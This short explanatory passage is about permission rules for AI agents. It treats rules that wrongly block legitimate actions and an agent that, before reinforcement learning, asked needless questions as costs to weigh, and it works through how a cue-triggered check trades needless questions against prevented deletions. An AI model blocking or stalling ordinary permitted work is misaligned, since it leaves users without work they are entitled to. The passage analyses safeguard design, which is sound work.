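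Rules can also block legitimate actions. A mistaken prohibition can do harm, so Brennan and colleagues recommend limiting prohibitions to specific situations. Li and Zhao list wrongly blocked actions among the open problems of their proposal, along with how to specify permissions for open-ended tasks and how to pass those permissions on when one agent delegates work to another.

A block needn't end the task, because the program can ask the user instead of refusing. If a rule blocks an action by mistake, the user has to answer a needless question, and developers can correct the rule without retraining the model. Suppose the program asks whenever it detects the cue that appears in 90% of hazardous tasks and 5% of ordinary ones. In 1,000 tasks, it would ask about 50 needless questions and prevent nine of ten deletions. The agent itself asked needless questions just as often before reinforcement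 learning. No rule covers the tenth deletion, so there is reason to preserve the agent's own caution as well.
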